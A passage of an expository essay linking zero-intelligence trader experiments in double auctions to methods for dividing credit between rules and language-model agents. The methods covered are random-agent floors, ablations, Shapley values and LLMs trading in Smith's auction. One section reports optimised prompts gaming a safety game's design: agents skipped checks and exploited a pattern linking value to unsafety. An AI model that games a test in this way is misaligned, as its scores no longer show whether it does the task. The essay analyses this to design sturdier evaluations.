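Efficiency could still be high. In the $5 market, random traders with enough time would realise all the possible gains. Every buyer with a value above $5 would eventually buy, no one with a lower value could, and it wouldn't matter which sellers they bought from. Later summaries have sometimes confused efficiency with price. *Fools Rush In* (2019) cites Cliff for the claim that random traders fall short of human efficiency in such markets, whereas *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) describes a failure of prices.

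People can make the same mistake at first. In Smith's market with identical sellers, prices stayed too high until real money was at stake. Motivated people can evidently correct the error in some way that random traders cannot.

Cliff and Bruten thought that a simple form of learning might be enough, and designed the *zero-intelligence-plus* trader, or ZIP, to test this. A ZIP trader sets its price using a profit margin:

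price = value or cost × (1 + margin)

A seller's margin is zero or higher. A buyer's is zero or negative, so a buyer with a value of $10 and a margin of −20% bids $8. After each bid or ask, the sellers compare their own prices with it and adjust:

- If another trader accepted the bid or ask, sellers with prices at or below it raise their margins, because they could probably have charged more.
- If a seller accepted a buyer's bid, sellers with prices at or above that bid lower their margins, because they would have missed the sale.
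- If nobody accepted a seller's ask, sellers with prices at or above that ask lower their margins, because buyers would probably have turned them down too.

Only sellers who still have something to sell lower their margins. Buyers follow the same rules in reverse.

Each adjustment is gradual. Suppose a seller with a cost of $5 and a margin of 60% is asking $8 when another seller accepts a bid of $7. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first seller moves 30% of the way from $8 to $7 and asks $7.70, a margin of 54%. The full method also carries over part of the previous adjustments and uses a random target near the latest bid or ask.

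This was enough to make groups of ZIP traders behave much more like people. Niu and Parsons report that in some markets, the gap between traders' actual and equilibrium profits was about a tenth as large as with random traders. Cliff and Bruten said ZIP slightly raised the estimate of how much intelligence a double auction requires.

Cliff describes experiments at IBM in 2001 in which ZIP traders also outperformed the people they traded against. ZIP traders scored 1.03 on average and people scored 0.88, where 1 appears to mean the profit that a group would earn in equilibrium. Cliff cautions that there was not much data, but the gap suggests that a trader's skill can affect who gets the gains even where random traders would realise nearly all the gains.

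### When good trades never run out

Random traders' prices become less variable during a period because the most profitable trades get used up. Brewer and colleagues illustrate this with a market whose equilibrium has six trades at a price between 55 and 60. In one possible order, the buyer with the highest value trades with the seller with the lowest cost, then the next buyer trades with the next seller, and so on.

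| Trade | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Width of the possible price range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 30 | 110 |
| 2 | 125 | 35 | 90 |
| 3 | 110 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| 5 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 6 | 65 | 55 | 10 |

The next buyer has a value of 50 and the next seller a cost of 60, so trading stops. The first price could be anything from 30 to 140, but the last must be between 55 and 65. Economists call this sequence of trades the *Marshallian path*. Random traders follow it loosely. In 1,000 simulated periods, the variance was 531 for all prices and 152 for the last price in each period.

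To test whether prices among human traders converge for the same reason, Brewer and colleagues designed a market in which profitable trades never ran out.

Sixteen undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology traded for real money in each of three experiments, which lasted two to three hours. Their values and costs appeared on their screens as private offers from the experimenter. When a participant used an offer, or two minutes passed, the software gave it to someone else in the same role, so there was always a buyer with a value of 140 and a seller with a cost of 30. The participants didn't know the offers circulated. Brewer and colleagues also simulated constrained random traders in the same conditions, with about 1.5 million trades for each set of values and costs.

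These are the results for the values and costs in the table above:

| Traders | Average price | Price variance |
|---|---|---|
| People, first 100 trades | 81.2 | 85.5 |
| People, last 93 of 793 trades | 63.4 | 6.5 |
| Random traders, throughout | 78.3 | 675 |

By the end, people's prices typically differed from their average by about 2.5, while random traders' prices always differed by about 26. People's prices also moved towards the new equilibrium each time the experimenters changed the values and costs without warning. The variance of people's prices fell in most of the other markets too, in one case from 245 to 5.7, though in another it was still 78 when the experiment ended. The variance of random traders' prices stayed high and constant under every set of values and costs.

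People's prices did not settle between 55 and 60, however, probably because the offers circulated at different speeds. A buyer with a value of 140 can trade almost immediately, and the software then passes that value to someone else, while a value of 65 may sit unused until it expires. High values therefore enter the market more often, which increases demand and raises the price. When Brewer and colleagues recalculated the equilibrium using how often each value and cost had actually come up, it fitted human prices well. In this market, the adjusted equilibrium was 80, also close to the random traders' average price of 78.3. But the adjustment uses the record of trading, so it could not have predicted either price beforehand.

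The experiment is strong evidence that human traders can reach stable prices without the supply of good trades shrinking, and that they contribute something to that stability that random traders can't. Brewer and colleagues leave open what it is. Learning from recent prices is an obvious candidate, given how well ZIP traders did with little else. The experiment doesn't measure efficiency, because when new trades keep appearing there is no fixed maximum to compare the gains with. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that they asked a different question from Gode and Sunder, who emphasized efficiency more than prices.

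### Markets with more than one season

Efficiency falls when traders have to plan ahead. Miller (2002), in *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders*, put constrained random traders into a market that Miller, Charles Plott and Vernon Smith had designed for human traders in the 1970s. The market had two seasons, with higher demand in the second, and buyers could carry units over from the first. The equilibrium price would be $1.40 in the first season and $2.00 in the second if buyers carried nothing over, and $1.70 in both if they carried over four units.

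In a session of five two-season periods, people found this equilibrium by trial and error. They carried over only one unit in the first period, and the price rose in the second season. They carried over more units in later periods, but in the fourth they carried over too many and the price crashed. Efficiency was 92.6% in the first period and between 95% and 100% in the others.

Random traders averaged 87.7% over 2,000 runs. They could not choose to wait for a lower price, so they bought for the second season whenever they could do so without a loss. In typical runs, prices were slightly above $2.00 in the first season and dropped to about $1.34 at the start of the second, when few buyers remained. Miller compares this to a bubble and a crash, although the traders knew nothing about price trends and could not speculate.

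The bubble may have arisen because Miller's programs always bought their most valuable unit first, which was often one for the second season. Miller therefore made demand the same in both seasons, gave each trader one unit per season, and made buyers fill their first-season needs first. The bubble remained, and efficiency was 88.8%, compared with 95.6% for the same values and costs in a single season. Efficiency averaged 83.2% in a version with 25 seasons, though no one had run that version with people.

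The auction and the traders' random bidding were the same throughout, so a floor is specific to both the institution and the environment. Gode and Sunder's 1993 results already showed this. Niu and Parsons reproduce figures in which the efficiency of unconstrained random traders ranged from 48.8% to 90.0% across Gode and Sunder's five markets, depending on the traders' values and costs.

Sunder accepts a related limit, reporting that efficiency declines in linked markets when traders hold stock between one market and the next, because market discipline weakens. Miller thought traders in the two-season market would probably need only simple rules for shopping around and planning ahead, but expected constantly changing conditions to be much harder.

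### Prediction markets

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests a 60% chance. Othman (2008) simulated one in *Zero-Intelligence Agents in Prediction Markets*, using agents that did not learn, reason or seek profit and whose beliefs varied widely. The prices reproduced findings from real prediction markets. Othman took this as evidence against theories that attribute such prices to expert, rational traders.

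Two years later, Othman and Tuomas Sandholm reached a much less favourable result in *When Do Markets with Simple Agents Fail?* (2010). Their agents arrive one at a time and trade with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and raises its price as agents buy. Othman and Sandholm showed that the order in which the agents arrive can drive the price to any value.

The order in which agents trade can determine how accurate a market is. Suppose each agent trades until the price matches its own estimate of the probability, then leaves. If three agents have estimates of 20%, 50% and 80%, the final price is the estimate of whoever trades last. If the true probability is 50%, the final price is exactly right when the agent with the 50% estimate trades last and off by 30 percentage points otherwise, even though the rules and agents are the same. To measure a floor for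 this market's accuracy, an evaluator would have to specify the order of arrival or average over many random orders.

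## Tests that divide credit between rules and agents

Economists worked out what the double auction contributes by changing the traders, the rules or the market while keeping everything else the same. The same approach works for language-model agents, and an evaluator can rerun software agents on the same task as often as the budget allows. The trading experiments suggest six tests. None of them rules out every other explanation for a good score, so most systems need several.

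### Replace every agent with a random one

The evaluator replaces every agent with a random one, keeps the task, rules and scoring the same, and averages the scores over many runs. This average is the floor, and the difference between it and the real agents' score is what those agents add under those rules. Strong rules can keep the difference small even when the agents are very capable.

A random trader only has to name a price, but random text would fail at almost any language task. A baseline score of zero would hide whatever the rules contribute, so the random agent needs some structure, and there are several ways to provide it.

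If the software accepts a fixed set of moves, the random agent can choose among the valid ones with equal probability. *RuleSmith* (2026), which uses language models as stand-in players to balance a strategy game, includes such an opponent. Two models of different sizes each won all the listed games against it. Both clearly play better than chance, but the result can't show which is better.

If the agents interact mainly through messages, the evaluator can shuffle the messages so that each agent receives ones that other agents wrote about other questions. The messages keep their usual length and style but lose their relevance. If debaters do just as well after reading arguments about a different question, the content of the arguments wasn't helping.

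Open-ended work such as programming has no list of valid moves for a random agent to choose from, so a much weaker model may have to serve as the baseline. A weak model still has some skill, so the gap between its score and the real agents' score understates what the real agents add. Ladley raises the same problem with ZIP traders, arguing that once baseline traders learn even a little, the comparison no longer separates the market's effect from that of strategy.

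Each way of building a random agent gives it some abilities, and the evaluator has to decide whether to credit them to the agents or to the rules, as with the ban on losses in Gode and Sunder's markets. On a question with four options, an agent that picks one at random is right 25% of the time, while an agent that types random letters is almost never right. If the software shows every agent four buttons, the rules account for that 25%. If real agents have to write their choice in a particular format, they need a skill that the agent that picks at random was given.

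*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests 18 language models in a two-agent game. Each agent chooses from a list of options whose values it can see, but one option is secretly unsafe. Only its partner can find out which one, by paying a fee and giving up a reward for other work, and can then post a warning. The team succeeds only if both agents choose their best safe option. Random agents succeeded 11.7% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models did worse, and nine of those never succeeded.

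One reason is that the random agent's moves were always valid, whereas Mistral NeMo 12B produced valid output only 7.4% of the time. Another is that the most valuable option in the main version of the game was always the unsafe one, so an agent that takes the most attractive option without waiting for a warning will always fail, while a random agent will sometimes succeed by chance. The floor set by the random agent is therefore not the lowest possible score. It is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points across three runs.

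An evaluator can reasonably assign a constraint to the rules or to the agent by looking at what happens when a real agent breaks it. If the software blocks the move and lets the agent try again without penalty, the constraint belongs to the rules. If the agent loses its turn, obeying the constraint is a skill, and the random agent should sometimes fail in the same way. If this is unclear, the evaluator can report one floor with the constraint and one without.

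### Remove the institution at equal compute

In this test, the evaluator keeps the agents and removes the rules that combine their work. For a debate among five agents, the evaluator could ask one agent to answer alone. The drop in score measures how much the rules add for those particular agents.

The comparison has to give the debaters and the agent working alone the same total compute. If five debaters use 2,000 tokens each, the single agent should get 10,000. Otherwise the result mixes the value of debate with the value of more computation.

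Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much the baseline matters in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*. They ran a small model, Pangu-7B, alone and in four multi-agent workflows. In "reflection", one agent answers and another criticises and revises the answer. In "plan-and-execute", one agent writes a plan and another follows it. The other two workflows were forms of debate. The researchers also ran the model alone in a mode that lets it reason at length before answering.

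| Task | Alone, direct answer | Best workflow, direct answers | Alone, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM-Hard) | 61.7% | 67.8% (reflection) | 65.9% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 86.9% | 91.8% (reflection) | 90.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 84.2% | 92.7% (plan-and-execute) | 95.7% |

Teamwork added 8.5 points over direct answers in programming, but the same model did better still by reasoning on its own. In the other two tasks, the best workflow beat the reasoning model by about two points. That lead is weak evidence for teamwork, because the best of four workflows was chosen after the fact and Li and colleagues did not equalise the number of tokens. When the agents in a workflow could also reason, the team beat the lone reasoning model by 1.5 points in science but trailed it by 1.4 in arithmetic and 4.3 in programming.

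Equal compute can mean equal tokens, calls, money or time, and a system may look better on one measure than another. Matching the average budget would still leave large differences on individual questions, because some of the debates ran to about 70,000 tokens.

It is also hard to define the absence of an institution. An agent given 10,000 tokens may have no use for more than 2,000. If the evaluator asks it for five separate answers instead, the evaluator needs a way to choose among them, and even a simple vote is an institution. Picking one at random comes closer to having no institution. In Malenfant's game, removing communication would also remove the agents' only source of information about the unsafe options. The evaluator therefore needs to report exactly what replaced the institution.

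### The two-by-two formula

Random agents and a missing institution can be combined in four ways. Let V(agents, rules) be the average score, with M for the model, Z for the random agent, I for the institution and 0 for its absence. The full system scores V(M,I), and random agents without an institution score V(Z,0). Then

interaction = V(M,I) − V(M,0) − V(Z,I) + V(Z,0)

The interaction between rules and agents is the rules' effect on real agents minus their effect on random ones. If it is zero, the two effects add up. If it is negative, rules and agents are *substitutes*, and having one reduces the value of the other. If it is positive, they are *complements*, and having one increases the value of the other.

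The table gives two illustrations with invented numbers.

| | Illustration 1: substitutes | Illustration 2: complements |
|---|---|---|
| V(Z,0): random agents, no institution | 20 | 0 |
| V(M,0): model, no institution | 50 | 5 |
| V(Z,I): random agents, institution | 80 | 0 |
| V(M,I): model, institution | 90 | 95 |
| Interaction | −20 | +90 |
| Shapley share of the rules | 50 | 45 |
| Shapley share of the agents | 20 | 50 |

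In the first illustration, the rules add 60 points for random agents but only 40 for the model, so the interaction is −20. In the second, the rules add nothing for random agents and 90 points for the model. This could happen if each member of a team holds part of the information they need and the rules give them a message board. Good agents can do little without the board, but it doesn't help agents that post nonsense.

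The last two rows use the *Shapley value*, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result. It adds the parts one at a time, records how much each raises the score, and averages over every possible order. In the first illustration, the rules add 60 points if they come first and 40 if they come second, for an average of 50. The agents add 30 if they come first and 10 if they come second, for an average of 20. The shares sum to 70, the full improvement from 20 to 90. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) divides rewards between two language-model agents the same way, averaging what an agent achieves alone and what it adds to its partner's result.

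With two parts, the Shapley value gives each part its effect in isolation plus half the interaction. Splitting the interaction equally is a convention, and no experiment could show it to be correct. The convention hardly matters unless the interaction is large, in which case it determines most of the answer. In the second illustration, the agents' share could be anything from 5 points, if they are added first, to 95, if they are added second. The share due to the model then has no single correct value, however precisely the evaluator measures the four scores.

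More specific questions still have definite answers. Replacing the agents with random ones under the same rules would lower V by V(M,I) − V(Z,I), which is 10 points in the first illustration and 95 in the second. Removing the institution would lower it by V(M,I) − V(M,0), which is 40 points in the first and 90 in the second.

The scale can also create an interaction. In the first illustration, adding the separate effects to the starting score would give 20 + 30 + 60 = 110. No system can score above 100, so at least 10 points of the negative interaction would appear however well the agents and rules worked together. Easy tasks make good agents and good rules look like substitutes, and an evaluator can check for this by adding harder tasks.

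### A two-by-two with real scores

The formula also works with a scaffold in place of the institution and a weaker model in place of the random agent. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested every combination of five scaffold parts: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The tools let the model search for information, and the other four parts are instructions in its prompt. Two of the models, versions of Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, answered 100 questions that require several steps of reasoning. The scores, given here out of 100, measure how closely the words of each answer matched the correct one.

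| Model | No scaffold | Tools only | All five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.7 | 28.4 | 21.0 |
| Llama 70B | 10.1 | 36.9 | 37.2 |

With tools as the scaffold, the interaction is +3.1, and the larger model's Shapley share is 7 of the 32 points gained. With all five parts, the interaction is +10.8, and the larger model's share rises to 11 of 32 points. The larger model scored almost the same with both scaffolds. Its share rose because the smaller model did worse with the full scaffold, so credit can depend heavily on a score that the deployed system never produces.

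Sampling error makes even these figures uncertain. The interaction combines four scores, so if their errors are independent and equally large, its error is twice that of a single score. When Liu repeated the 8B tests ten times, the scores had standard deviations of 4 to 5 points. An interaction measured from single runs would then have an error of about 8 to 10 points, so +3.1 could not be distinguished from zero and +10.8 would remain in doubt.

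### Two things that "agent performance" can mean

Zhu and colleagues argue that the phrase "LLM agent performance" covers two different comparisons, one between models in the same scaffold and one between complete systems. They use an analogy from motorsport. A test bench compares engines, but a lap time also depends on the driver, the tyres and the strategy, so a faster lap doesn't prove that the car has a better engine.

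They ask evaluators to declare a *candidate boundary*, which separates what is being compared from its surroundings, and a *condition policy*, which states whether the surroundings stay fixed or vary. If the candidate is a model, its prompts, memory, tool software and rules for retrying failed calls are part of the surroundings and should be the same for every model. If the candidate is a complete system, its developers may tune all of these. Changing the prompt therefore tests whether a model's result is robust, but it turns a complete system into a different candidate.

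In the notation above, a comparison of models is V(M₁,I) − V(M₂,I), and a comparison of systems is V(M₁,I₁) − V(M₂,I₂). If model A scores 70 in a shared scaffold and 75 in its own, while model B scores 65 and 80, A leads the comparison of models but B leads the comparison of systems. Zhu and colleagues want leaderboards to keep the two rankings separate.

Zhu and colleagues defend testing models in a fixed scaffold against the objection that this creates artificial conditions and that evaluators should use the agents companies deploy. They reply that developers may have built a deployed agent around one model, so putting another model into it partly tests compatibility. They concede that no reference scaffold is neutral, and say a comparison of models holds only for the scaffold used.

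Liu's results suggest that this concession is important. With tools alone, the larger Llama model led by 8.5 points. Adding reflection lowered the smaller model's score by 7.2 points and raised the larger model's by the same amount, so the lead grew to 22.9 points. These are single runs, but if the pattern holds, two evaluators who each fixed a different scaffold could follow all of Zhu and colleagues' advice and still report very different gaps. Comparing the models in several scaffolds would reveal this problem.

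### Remove one rule at a time

To find out which rules matter, the evaluator can switch one off, leave everything else in place and run the system again. The drop in the score shows what that rule adds to a system that already has all the others.

The effect of removing a rule from the full system can be very different from what the rule adds in other combinations. Suppose a system has two checkers, either of which would catch every error. It scores 90 with one or both and 60 with neither. Removing either checker alone changes nothing, so each looks worthless, although together they add 30 points. The Shapley value credits each with 15. If the system needed both checkers to catch anything, removing either would lower the score by all 30 points, and each would seem responsible for the entire gain.

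Testing every combination avoids this problem. Liu's tests of all 32 combinations show how much the 8B model's results depend on the starting point. The figures are changes in score, in points.

| Part | Added to the bare model | Added to tools alone | Contribution to the full scaffold | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | +23.7 | – | +18.3 | +17.7 |
| Structured reasoning | +5.2 | −6.8 | +6.8 | +2.8 |
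| Reflection | +0.3 | −7.2 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Memory | +2.8 | −10.4 | −4.4 | −1.6 |
| Planning | −3.7 | −8.0 | −0.3 | −2.9 |

Structured reasoning appears useful when it is removed from the full scaffold but harmful when it is added to the tools. The evidence for such reversals, which Liu emphasises, is thin. They come from a single run, and none of the 20 largest passed a significance test that allowed for the number of comparisons. In the ten repeated runs, adding memory to the tools lowered the score by only 0.6 points on average, compared with 10.4 in the table. A model that adds up the separate effects of the five parts also predicts the 32 scores better than one that includes interactions between pairs.

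The large effect of tools is much better established, although part of it may not come from searching. The tool instructions also told the model how to submit an answer, so removing them took away both the search tools and the directions for submitting. Before crediting a rule with an effect, an evaluator should check what else was removed along with it.

Removing text from a prompt also shortens it, which could itself change the score. Liu tested this by replacing scaffold parts with meaningless text of the same length. Prompts with two real parts scored 19.8, and padded prompts scored 3.1. But 3.1 is below the bare model's score, so the padding seems to have replaced the tools as well. A better control would keep the tools and pad only the other parts.

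Language model agents, like human traders, may change their behavior when the rules change. In Malenfant's game, GPT-5.6 Sol paid to check its partner's options 98.9% of the time when the fee was 0.15, and 4.4% of the time when it was 0.40. Testing the same rule change with random agents, as Gode and Sunder did with price ceilings, estimates its direct effect, separate from any change in the agents' behavior.

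The Shapley value is only one way to average over combinations. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces this kind of attribution back to Lloyd Shapley and to John Banzhaf, who studied power in voting. Banzhaf's method gives every combination of the other parts equal weight. Applied to Liu's scores, it credits the tools with 16.2 points, compared with 17.7 under the Shapley value. Unlike Shapley shares, Banzhaf's shares don't have to add up to the total improvement.

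### Replace a single agent

An evaluator can also replace one agent and keep its teammates. The change in the score shows how much the team depends on that agent, or on having a capable model in that role.

Li and colleagues tried three models in three roles, keeping the rest of the workflow fixed. Scores ranged from 79.3% to 92.1% depending on which model revised the answers, but varied by little more than one point depending on which model wrote the plan or combined the answers. Revision may demand more skill, but the task could also explain the difference, because they tested revision on programming, planning on arithmetic and combining on science questions. A reviser can also rewrite a program from scratch, in which case its score partly measures how well it programs alone.

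A test that holds the other agents' messages fixed leaves out how those agents would react to a change. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that in a live team, one agent's action affects the result partly through what the other agents do next. For example, replacing a planner may lead the executor to ignore the plan, and the change in the team's score then reflects both the planner and the executor's response. Qi and colleagues describe a method that separates an action's effect through other agents from its effect through the environment.

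Single replacements have the same weakness as single removals. In a vote among nine similar agents, replacing one will rarely change the result, even if all nine contribute to it. Several researchers have therefore calculated Shapley values for agents. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents of different sizes propose strategies, vote on one another's proposals and, in one version, share a memory of earlier tasks. The calculation removes an agent from all its roles at once. Without the memory, the largest agent had the highest Shapley value in every kind of task, even where the auction chose other agents more often. Counting how often the auction chose each agent would have missed whatever the largest agent contributed as a voter.

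Adding the shared memory lowered the largest agent's value and generally raised the smaller agents' values. The models were the same with and without the memory, so their credit depended on this rule. The result is consistent with the memory partly substituting for a large model.

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method within a single agent. It divides the work into planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and assigns each to either a strong or a weak model, which gives 16 combinations. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model and Llama 3 8B as the weak one, the success rate in mathematics rose from 18.0% to 83.4%. Action accounted for 44 of those 65 points. In tasks that involve operating a computer, reasoning accounted for 46 of 60 points.

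They also used the values to choose the best model for each part. The resulting mixtures beat every model used alone in four of seven kinds of task, tied with the best one in two, and did worse in mathematics, scoring 83.8% compared with 86.6% for Qwen2.5 alone. The values seem to be a useful but unreliable guide to which combinations will work well.

The Shapley values also depend on the baseline model. When Yang and colleagues replaced the weak baseline with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the values changed. Pairs of models kept the same order 92% of the time for reasoning and 86% for action, but only 58% for reflection, compared with the 50% expected from random orderings. A small Shapley value may therefore reflect the baseline more than the model being tested.

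The method is hard to scale because the number of possible teams doubles with each added agent. Five agents can form 32 teams, counting the empty one, and ten can form 1,024. If the agents don't communicate and a simple rule combines their answers, an evaluator can drop an answer and recalculate the result. If they do communicate, every team has to do the task again. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) therefore uses Shapley values only in the first case, and otherwise asks a language model to judge each agent's contribution from the transcript. This takes less computation, but it relies on the model's opinion instead of measuring how each agent affects the result.

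Other researchers use Shapley values to train agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes dividing a team's reward by Shapley value, with negative values for agents that make the team worse. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) reports an average score of 32.6 for a system trained with Shapley-based credit, compared with 30.8 for the best multi-agent method without it. Better training results are a good reason to use Shapley-based credit, but they don't prove that it assigns credit for past performance correctly.

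### Change the environment so that the help disappears

Institutions often work because of some feature of the environment. For example, voting helps when agents make different mistakes, so an evaluator could give all the voters the same misleading document and measure how far the group's score drops. Because the agents and the rules stay the same, the drop shows how much the original result depended on the voters making different mistakes.

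Rewritten prompts helped the agents in Malenfant's game because of an unintended pattern in its design. Malenfant used GEPA, a method that rewrites an agent's prompt to raise its score, on the model Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which agents checked each other's options fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompts told each agent to assume that its most valuable option was unsafe and take the next best, which worked because the most valuable option was always unsafe in that version of the game.

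Malenfant then kept the prompts but changed the pattern linking an option's value to its safety. Team success fell to 12.5% when value no longer predicted whether an option was unsafe, and to zero when the least valuable option was always the unsafe one. With Claude Opus 4.8, three optimised prompts all reached 100% in the original game. The one that made the agents check every time still scored 100% after both changes, but the other two relied on the original pattern and failed just as Muse did.

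Changing the environment may itself make the task easier or harder. If the least valuable option is always the unsafe one, an agent that picks the most valuable option will always be right, even without a warning. Opus with its original prompt scored 100% in that version while checking only 0.3% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at the score might credit the team's cooperation. Running random and trivial agents in each new environment would show whether such a shortcut exists.

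Malenfant's training method, CREDIT, makes shortcuts harder to use. It creates four versions of each case with the same visible text, which differ in which of each agent's two most valuable options is unsafe. A fixed rule based on the visible text can lead both agents to the right choice in only one of the four versions, so its success rate can't exceed 25%. The same design would work as a test of whether agents use the information their institution gives them.

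### Score each member as well as the group

The last test leaves the system unchanged but records more about it. For each agent, the evaluator measures whether it did its part, whether it passed on what it learned, and whether the others used that information. These measurements can show where a failure occurred, not just that the group failed. In Malenfant's game, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 0.6B both had a team success rate of zero. Gemma checked its partner's options 77.8% of the time but rarely passed on a correct warning, while Qwen hardly ever checked.

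Individual scores can mislead if they reward the wrong thing. An agent that checks its partner's options pays a fee and loses the chance to earn a reward for its own work. Fable 5 earned that individual reward 71% of the time and would rank first by that measure, but its teams never succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol's teams always succeeded, although it never earned the individual reward.

Counting how often agents check is better but still imperfect, because a check is useful only if it changes what someone does. CREDIT therefore replays the rest of the game with and without the check, and gives credit only if checking improves the result by more than what the agents give up to check. The evaluator must be able to rewind the environment, which is easy in a text game but much harder once agents have sent emails or spent money.

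## Language models trading in Smith's auction

The double auction is a good test for language models because economists already know how people and random programs perform in it. Struski and colleagues had language models trade in test 1 from Smith's 1962 study, and the models did worse than Smith's students. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, argues from Smith's results and from Gode and Sunder's that a market's rules matter even more when the traders are software. If so, the models should have done well, because this auction requires little skill from its traders.

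### Twenty-two copies of one model

Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with values and costs from $0.75 to $3.25, and all 22 agents ran on the same model. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model traded in ten separate markets of five rounds.

In each round, every agent could trade one unit. The software repeatedly picked a random agent that had not yet traded and let it name a price or pass. A buyer's bid had no effect unless it beat the standing bid. If the bid reached the standing ask, the two agents traded at the ask and left the round. Sellers followed the same rules in reverse. A round lasted at most 300 turns. The prompt instructed agents never to trade at a loss, but the software did not enforce this.

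As in Smith's session, the equilibrium is six trades at $2.00. Pairing the six highest values with the six lowest costs shows where the largest possible gains come from:

$2.50 + $2.00 + $1.50 + $1.00 + $0.50 + $0 = $7.50

The buyer and seller in the sixth trade both have a limit price of $2.00, so their trade adds no gains, and five well-chosen trades are enough for full efficiency. The table gives average efficiency in each round and the gains in dollars.

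| Round | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% ($3.53) | 83% ($6.23) | 79% ($5.93) |
| 2 | 59% ($4.43) | 70% ($5.25) | 86% ($6.45) |
| 3 | 56% ($4.20) | 66% ($4.95) | 89% ($6.68) |
| 4 | 36% ($2.70) | 58% ($4.35) | 89% ($6.68) |
| 5 | 67% ($5.03) | 72% ($5.40) | 91% ($6.83) |

Price dispersion, measured as Smith measured it, was higher than in the human session in every round.

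| Round | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Smith's students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1 | 24.7 | 27.6 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 18.2 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 18.6 | 25.7 | 12.6 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 20.9 | 13.6 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 28.1 | 11.7 | 3.5 |

Only GPT-5.4 mini improved more or less steadily, as the students had. By the last round its prices were typically 23 cents from equilibrium, compared with 7 cents for the students. Gemini got worse, going from 5.4 trades in the first round to 3.3 in the fourth.

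The gap between people and models is clearer in prices than in efficiency. According to the survey, Smith's markets were almost fully efficient nearly from the start, but the trade counts from test 1 are not enough to tell whether the students were more efficient than GPT-5.4 mini in the first three rounds. In round 4, the students were at most about four percentage points ahead. Every round of the students' session must have been more efficient than GPT-5.4, which reached only 36%.

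Oddly, the smallest model did best. Struski and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to study model size. In a smaller double auction that Chupilkin (2026) ran for *Artificial Institutions*, the larger model did better, with GPT-5 realising 89.1% of the possible gains and GPT-5 mini 80.4%.

### One cent at a time

Efficiency was low mainly because agents who improved a quote usually did so by one cent, as the order records show. If the first bid is $1.00 and the first ask is $3.00, agents who move a cent at a time need 200 turns to make one trade, which leaves 100 turns for all the other trades. Some turns also go to agents who can't do anything useful, such as a buyer whose value is already below the standing bid.

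Improving on the best bid or ask by one cent makes sense for each agent, because it gives the agent the best offer at almost no loss of profit. But another agent can easily beat that offer, and the round may end before anyone trades. The models differed in how large a gap between the best bid and ask they would accept to avoid this. GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the gap had almost closed, and averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round. Gemini would trade across a gap of about 50 cents, which produced more trades, at widely scattered prices. In the GPT-5.4 mini markets, buyers accepted gaps of around 25 cents while sellers mostly waited.

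The prompt mentioned a cap on orders without giving the number, but the market history numbered the turns, so after the first round an agent could have worked out roughly when a round would end. Gemini was the only model whose reasoning the researchers could read. It used words such as "secure" and "guarantee" more often when it closed a gap, and words such as "maximize" and "increment" more often when it made a small move. Struski and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its decisions.

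Missed trades may not explain the whole loss. In round 4, GPT-5.4's markets averaged 2.2 trades. Two trades between the best-placed buyers and sellers would have produced a gain of $4.50, but the average gain was $2.70. Either the number of trades varied greatly between the ten markets, or the agents with the most to gain often failed to trade.

A plausible reason for the second possibility is that constrained random traders' offers carry some information about their values, while one-cent steps hide it. If the standing bid is $1.60, buyers with values of $3.25 and $2.25 will both bid $1.61. The auction then cannot favour the one with the higher value, and which buyer leads depends mostly on whose turn it is.

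Struski and colleagues accept that more turns might have produced more trades, but argue that slow convergence is itself a failing. That is a fair criticism if the agents are to be used in a market with a closing time. But the loss can't be attributed to the agents alone, because it comes from their habit of changing prices in small steps combined with two rules, one that accepts any improvement and one that ends the round after 300 turns. If the software had required steps of at least 25 cents, closing a $2.00 gap would have taken at most eight turns.

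An early attempt at the same experiment also suggests that the rule for ending a round matters. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (Jia and Yuan, 2024) gave Smith's values and costs to ChatGPT-4.0. Rounds had no fixed number of turns. When agents stopped posting prices, the system sent a final call, and trading closed only if three final calls brought no change. Four of the five rounds had six trades and the other had five. GPT-5.4 and Gemini averaged fewer trades in all but one of their rounds, although ChatGPT-4.0 is a much older model. The final calls may explain the difference, but the two studies also matched offers differently.

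Jia and Yuan read too much into one session when they concluded that language models could not reach equilibrium. They based this conclusion on dispersion, which jumped from 4.2 in the first round to 20.0 in the second before ending at 2.7. But dispersion was lower than among Smith's students in both the first round and the last, and five numbers from a single market are too few to tell a failure to learn from noise.

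### The missing random traders

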